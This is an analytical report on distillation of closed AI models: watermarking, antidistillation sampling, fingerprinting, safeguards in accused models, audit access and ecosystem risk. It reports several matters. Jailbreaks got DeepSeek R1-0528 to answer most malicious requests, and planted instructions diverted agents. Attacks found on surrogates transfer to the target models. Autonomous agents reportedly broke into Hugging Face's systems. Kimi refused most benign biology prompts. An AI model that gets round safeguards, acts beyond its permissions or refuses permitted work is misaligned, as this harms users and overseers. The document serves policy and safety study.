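A student trained on watermarked answers picks up a weak preference for the same green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting this training with a chance of error below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the student's training text carried the watermark. Detecting the preference requires much more text than detecting a watermark in a single answer. If 51% of the student's tokens are green instead of 50%, the test needs about 45,000 tokens to reach a z of 4.2.

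Watermarking seems to affect ordinary users very little. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google compared watermarked and ordinary answers in a live test of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated the two about equally. Their method differs from the green list, and other methods may affect quality more. A watermark gives the provider evidence of copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it, and a surrogate that carries the watermark is no more likely to refuse a harmful request.

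Anti-distillation sampling tries to make answers less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, have the target choose each token v with a probability proportional to

exp( ln p(v) / τ + λΔ(v) ),

where p(v) is the target's normal probability and τ is a temperature that controls how random the choice is. Δ(v) is an estimate of how much a student would be harmed by training on that token, and λ sets how strongly this counts. If two tokens are equally likely but λΔ is 0.7 higher for one of them, the target picks that one about twice as often.

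On mathematics problems, students learned less from these altered traces than from ordinary ones, even when the teacher was equally accurate in both. But a larger λ also makes the teacher less accurate, so paying customers would get worse answers. The experiments used long reasoning traces, which offer many chances to change a token without changing the result, whereas a short factual answer offers few.

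The US agencies recommend a selective version, in which providers subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, but a wrongly suspected customer would be worse off than if the provider had blocked the request, because they may rely on a slightly worse answer with no error message to warn them. That risk would be hard to justify for a medical model. Researchers who study a closed model through its answers could also unknowingly study altered ones.

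### Tests on a suspect model

A provider can look for signs that another company's released model learned from its own. One such sign is a fingerprint, a response that copies of the provider's model give much more often than unrelated models do. Suppose that 60% of known copies give some unusual response and only 2% of unrelated models do. Finding that response in a suspect model multiplies the odds that the model is a copy by 30. But the provider has to know both percentages, and the second is hard to estimate because unrelated models may have learned from the same public text.

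As DeepSeek's statement about its web data illustrates, if many web pages contain ChatGPT's answers, a model trained on those pages may imitate ChatGPT's phrases, or even call itself ChatGPT, even if its developer never sent a prompt to OpenAI. Less obvious habits, such as the optional steps that Yang and colleagues compared in agents, are better evidence. Testing for them doesn't affect the target's ordinary users, because it happens entirely on the suspect model.

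A test for inherited weights would miss this sort of copying. A surrogate's weights come from the open model it started as, so the test would trace it to that model and not to the closed one that supplied the answers.

Jahan and Sun propose a prototype detector called DistillGuard++, which combines watermarks in the target's behaviour, a model of refusal patterns and a comparison of the meaning of answers. They describe it as lightweight and effective at identifying surrogates that have lost their safety behaviour. Refusal patterns seem to be weak evidence of where a model came from, because Jahan and Sun's surrogate gave unsafe replies to 86% of the harmful test prompts, and a model with no safety training might do much the same. The refusal component could help a hospital recognise an unsafe model, but linking that model to a particular target would depend mainly on the watermarks and the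 comparison of answers.

### Safeguards in the accused companies' models

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". In October it wrote, more carefully, that companies had in practice released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes missing safeguards only as a possibility when copiers reproduce a model's abilities.

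Published tests of DeepSeek support the October version. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested three DeepSeek models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of presenting requests that gets round refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. These tests measure how well safeguards resist an attack, so they don't show how often R1-0528 refuses a harmful request made in plain words.

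Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, by contrast, refused about 95% of all prompts in the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, including most of the benign ones. The US agencies accuse Moonshot of training an earlier Kimi K2 model on GPT-4o data. If they are right, copying from an American model evidently didn't leave the K2 series without refusals. Refusing almost everything is a crude safeguard, and some of the refusals may have come from a separate filter that someone running the weights privately wouldn't have. Even so, the claim that distilled models lack safeguards is too strong.

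Alibaba's older models also did reasonably well. In Tang and Yen's tests, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests far less often than Mistral-Small, whose French developer the US agencies don't accuse of anything. But Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and according to the advisory, it distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. The comparison therefore can't show the effect of the alleged copying, though it does show that companies' refusal rates can differ for unrelated reasons.

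One such reason is that a developer may put little effort into safety training, or may do it early and then weaken it with later training on coding and mathematics. Another is that an open-weight model reaches its users without the classifiers that surround many closed services, so comparing it with a closed service may partly measure those classifiers. Finally, Jahan and Sun built their model from a target's answers alone, but the accused companies add their own data and training, which can restore refusals or remove more of them.

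A copier can also use a target's answers to make its own model more cautious. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to make its models more cautious about politics, although it also released a model with weak protection against malicious requests.

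Even when refusals disappear after training on a target's answers, the target may not be the cause. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on answers written by people and, separately, on answers from an OpenAI model. Harmful replies increased about three-quarters as much after training on the human answers as after training on the model's, although the two datasets also had different prompts. To show that distillation caused a low refusal rate, an evaluator would need a control like Rath's, with the same starting model and prompts but answers from another source.

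## What copying shows about the limits of safeguards on a closed model

A provider's safeguards can work exactly as intended and still have no effect on a surrogate. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A closed model's safeguards check one request and one answer at a time.
2. The provider has to answer benign requests.
3. Those answers can train an open model and make it more capable.
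4. Whoever holds the open model's weights decides what it refuses.
5. So the target's refusals protect the target and not its copies.

### Single answers and benign requests

Trained refusals depend on the current conversation, and most classifiers also check only one exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is often too little information to recognise misuse. A phishing email reads like any other work email. The malicious part is the web page it links to, which isn't in the model's input, so the only way a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails is to refuse to write emails at all. Benign-only distillation is an extreme case of the same problem, because every prompt and every answer is harmless and any harm depends on what the copier does later.

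Providers also monitor whole accounts, so the first premise is true of refusals and classifiers but not of everything a provider does. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of monitoring is much easier than building safety into a model, since analysts can take their time and may have hundreds of requests from an account to look at. But monitoring often works after the fact, which is a weakness against copying because closing an account doesn't take back the answers it has already received.

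*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for material that is harmful however it is used. Refusing works well there because the answer itself is harmful.

The second premise holds for commercial reasons, and providers can make exceptions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a developer would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure it couldn't help a bioterrorist. Some models in *RefusalBench* came close to that in one field. Less drastically, a provider could answer specialised questions only for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, already describes the reverse arrangement, in which trusted users get exemptions from the company's classifiers. Vetting would make answers in a sensitive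 field harder to collect, but it would also hinder researchers who can't easily prove who they are. It wouldn't affect a copier who only needs answers to everyday questions.

### How much ability the answers add

The third premise is true, but the size of the effect varies widely. Broad imitation of ChatGPT mostly copied its style, while narrower imitation and training on reasoning traces passed on real ability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model on benign answers from a safeguarded model recovered about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and a stronger closed one in a hazardous field. In the paper's comparison of harmful and benign training data, harmful data recovered 50.9% of the gap and benign data 33.7%, so the safeguards still cut the gain by about a third.

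A share of a gap isn't an amount of ability. The share is

(surrogate's score − starting model's score) / (target's score − starting model's score).

Recovering 40% of the gap to a target that scores 80 adds 12 points if the starting model scores 50, but only about half a point if the starting model scores 78.8.

The gap between open and closed models is sometimes small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to misuse, on which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below one of the company's leading closed models in August 2025. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. When the gap is this small, someone copying the closed model would gain almost nothing from its answers, and its refusals would withhold little that an open model lacks.

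But the best models on that test scored within five points of a human expert's estimated score, so the test may not separate strong models well. Closed models can also pull ahead again, as GPT-6 Astra did in the *K2-Horizon* comparison. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimates that open models generally lag by less than a year. Copying therefore matters most in the months when a closed model is well ahead of any model people can download.

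### Who controls the copy

The fourth premise is the most secure. Anyone can modify an open-weight model without its developer's consent, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that people have fine-tuned many such models to disable their safeguards. A provider can correct a closed model for every user at once, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a correction to an open-weight model works only if its users choose to install it. A surrogate likewise keeps any dangerous advice it learned from the target, even after the provider fixes the target.

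Someone who holds a model's weights can add or remove refusals, but removing them can't give the model knowledge it never had. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the pretraining data protects open models more robustly, although the report calls the available techniques immature overall.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't mean that safeguards on closed models are useless. They still stop people from misusing the target directly, which takes far less skill than training a model. Someone who builds a surrogate instead usually gets only part of the target's ability.

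### Classifiers outside the model

A surrogate can also put the target at risk. Angell and colleagues found that inputs that defeat a distilled surrogate's refusals more often defeat the target's too. All their targets were open-weight models that they ran without a provider's classifiers, so the result applies to refusals in the weights and not to a complete commercial service.

Angell and colleagues conclude that strengthening a model's trained refusals can't fix this weakness, and they recommend separate classifiers. A provider can audit, adjust or replace a classifier without retraining the model. With a separate classifier, the model no longer has to balance helpfulness against caution while it writes, and the classifier can check the finished answer. Angell and colleagues didn't test any classifiers, so their experiments are evidence against relying on trained refusals alone but support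 classifiers only indirectly.

The recommendation is still sensible, because a classifier has different weights from the target and may block an answer even if the target shares a weakness that someone finds in a surrogate. How much this helps depends on how independent the classifier is. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, uses the protected model's activations, so it may miss a harmful request that the model represents as harmless.

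Classifiers that block harmful content do very little to prevent copying, because benign answers contain nothing for them to block. They also stay on the provider's servers, so a surrogate runs without them unless its holder adds some.

### Why a surrogate is poor evidence in an audit

An evaluator can't use a surrogate to determine which prompts a closed model refuses. In Jahan and Sun's experiment, the surrogate's refusals matched the closed model's poorly, and even a close match might come from the model the surrogate was trained from.

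A surrogate is attractive because outsiders can otherwise see so little of a closed model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor see the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model's development, such as its training data and the developer's internal test results.

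One objection to black-box audits is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee how a system will behave on all the others. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic and gets no harmful answers. The auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such traffic is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For a service with a million requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 harmful answers daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to requests designed to cause a failure.

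Auditors with only black-box access also can't study a service's filters separately from its model. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

White-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only look for signs of this in the model's answers. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's activations at all. If they can't, the model probably isn't adapting to them. The auditor could run the same check on a surrogate, but finding nothing in the surrogate's activations would give no assurance about the target's.

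*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system's internal design, and is easy to repeat. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong, because a provider might recognise an auditor's requests and treat them differently. But black-box tests still examine the actual system, so an evaluator who wants to know what a closed model refuses will learn more by testing that model, with the provider's permission, than by testing a surrogate.

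How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. In another task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input, and access to the model's internal layers was decisive. For detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to a single hidden layer brought most of the benefit. More access didn't always help with kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on.

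Goyal and colleagues didn't study refusals, and their first two tasks used small classifiers made for the purpose. Still, a refusal rate, like the gap between two groups, is an average over many queries, so an auditor may be able to estimate it well from outside. Finding out whether a provider gives auditors special treatment probably requires inside access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes auditors' grey-box and white-box access as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Developers have a reason for caution, because activations and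 gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper suggests on-site evaluations, or an interface that lets auditors run their tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

A surrogate has legitimate uses in an audit. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to a mock version of a model, develop their tests on it, and submit the tests for the developer to run on the real one. A surrogate could serve as the mock version and help auditors find mistakes in their methods and decide what to look for, but only results from the real model would count as findings about it.

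With a suitable control, a surrogate is also direct evidence of what someone can build from the target's answers, whether or not the two models' refusals are similar.

### Risk across all available models

Testing models one at a time misses some of the danger. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse several models together even when each one is safe on its own. A surrogate makes such a combination more lasting, because it puts some of the target's ability into weights that the target's provider doesn't control.

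This is a reason to judge risk across all available models. Many developers already consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond some baseline, such as the tools people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach and report that its results vary by harm. A group that included them judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent.

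Anthropic goes further and argues in its policy that the risk from the whole ecosystem is what matters to society. It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this argument changed the company's commitments. Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't match them. It now commits to weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real and prefer an honest policy to promises that a company won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

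The case for holding each provider responsible for its own model rests mainly on doubts about comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons. The idea is that a company adds little risk by lowering its safeguards if an equally capable model with weaker ones is already available. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if would-be misusers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Jones and colleagues' findings cast doubt on the last condition. For accidents such as bad health advice, the risk grows with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model adds harm even if the first is just as bad. Companies also have trouble verifying how good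 a competitor's safeguards are.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over what was already available, every release looks minor, but the total rises by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide this growth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) finds that developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline is fixed, such as the technology of 2023, or includes the riskiest models now available. Including models in the baseline that competitors are only expected to release could be worse still. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

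Copying can also make the comparison circular. Suppose a closed model's answers help to train an open one. The provider then compares its next model with that open model and concludes that the new release adds little risk. But the open model got some of its capability from the provider's earlier answers. A baseline from before either the closed model or the open one existed would show the whole increase in risk.

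Judging risk across all models is therefore the better way to estimate the total danger, but it is a weak reason for a provider to relax its own safeguards. Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve a risk report if marginal risk is a major part of the decision to go ahead. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, its 2025 framework requires it to stay more protective than that competitor.

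Courts may not accept the comparison as a defence either. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a worker who develops a fatal disease after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. The law is unsettled on whether similar reasoning would apply to a provider whose model's answers were used to train someone else's model. A provider could at least estimate its contribution before release by testing how much an open model improves when trained on the new model's benign answers.
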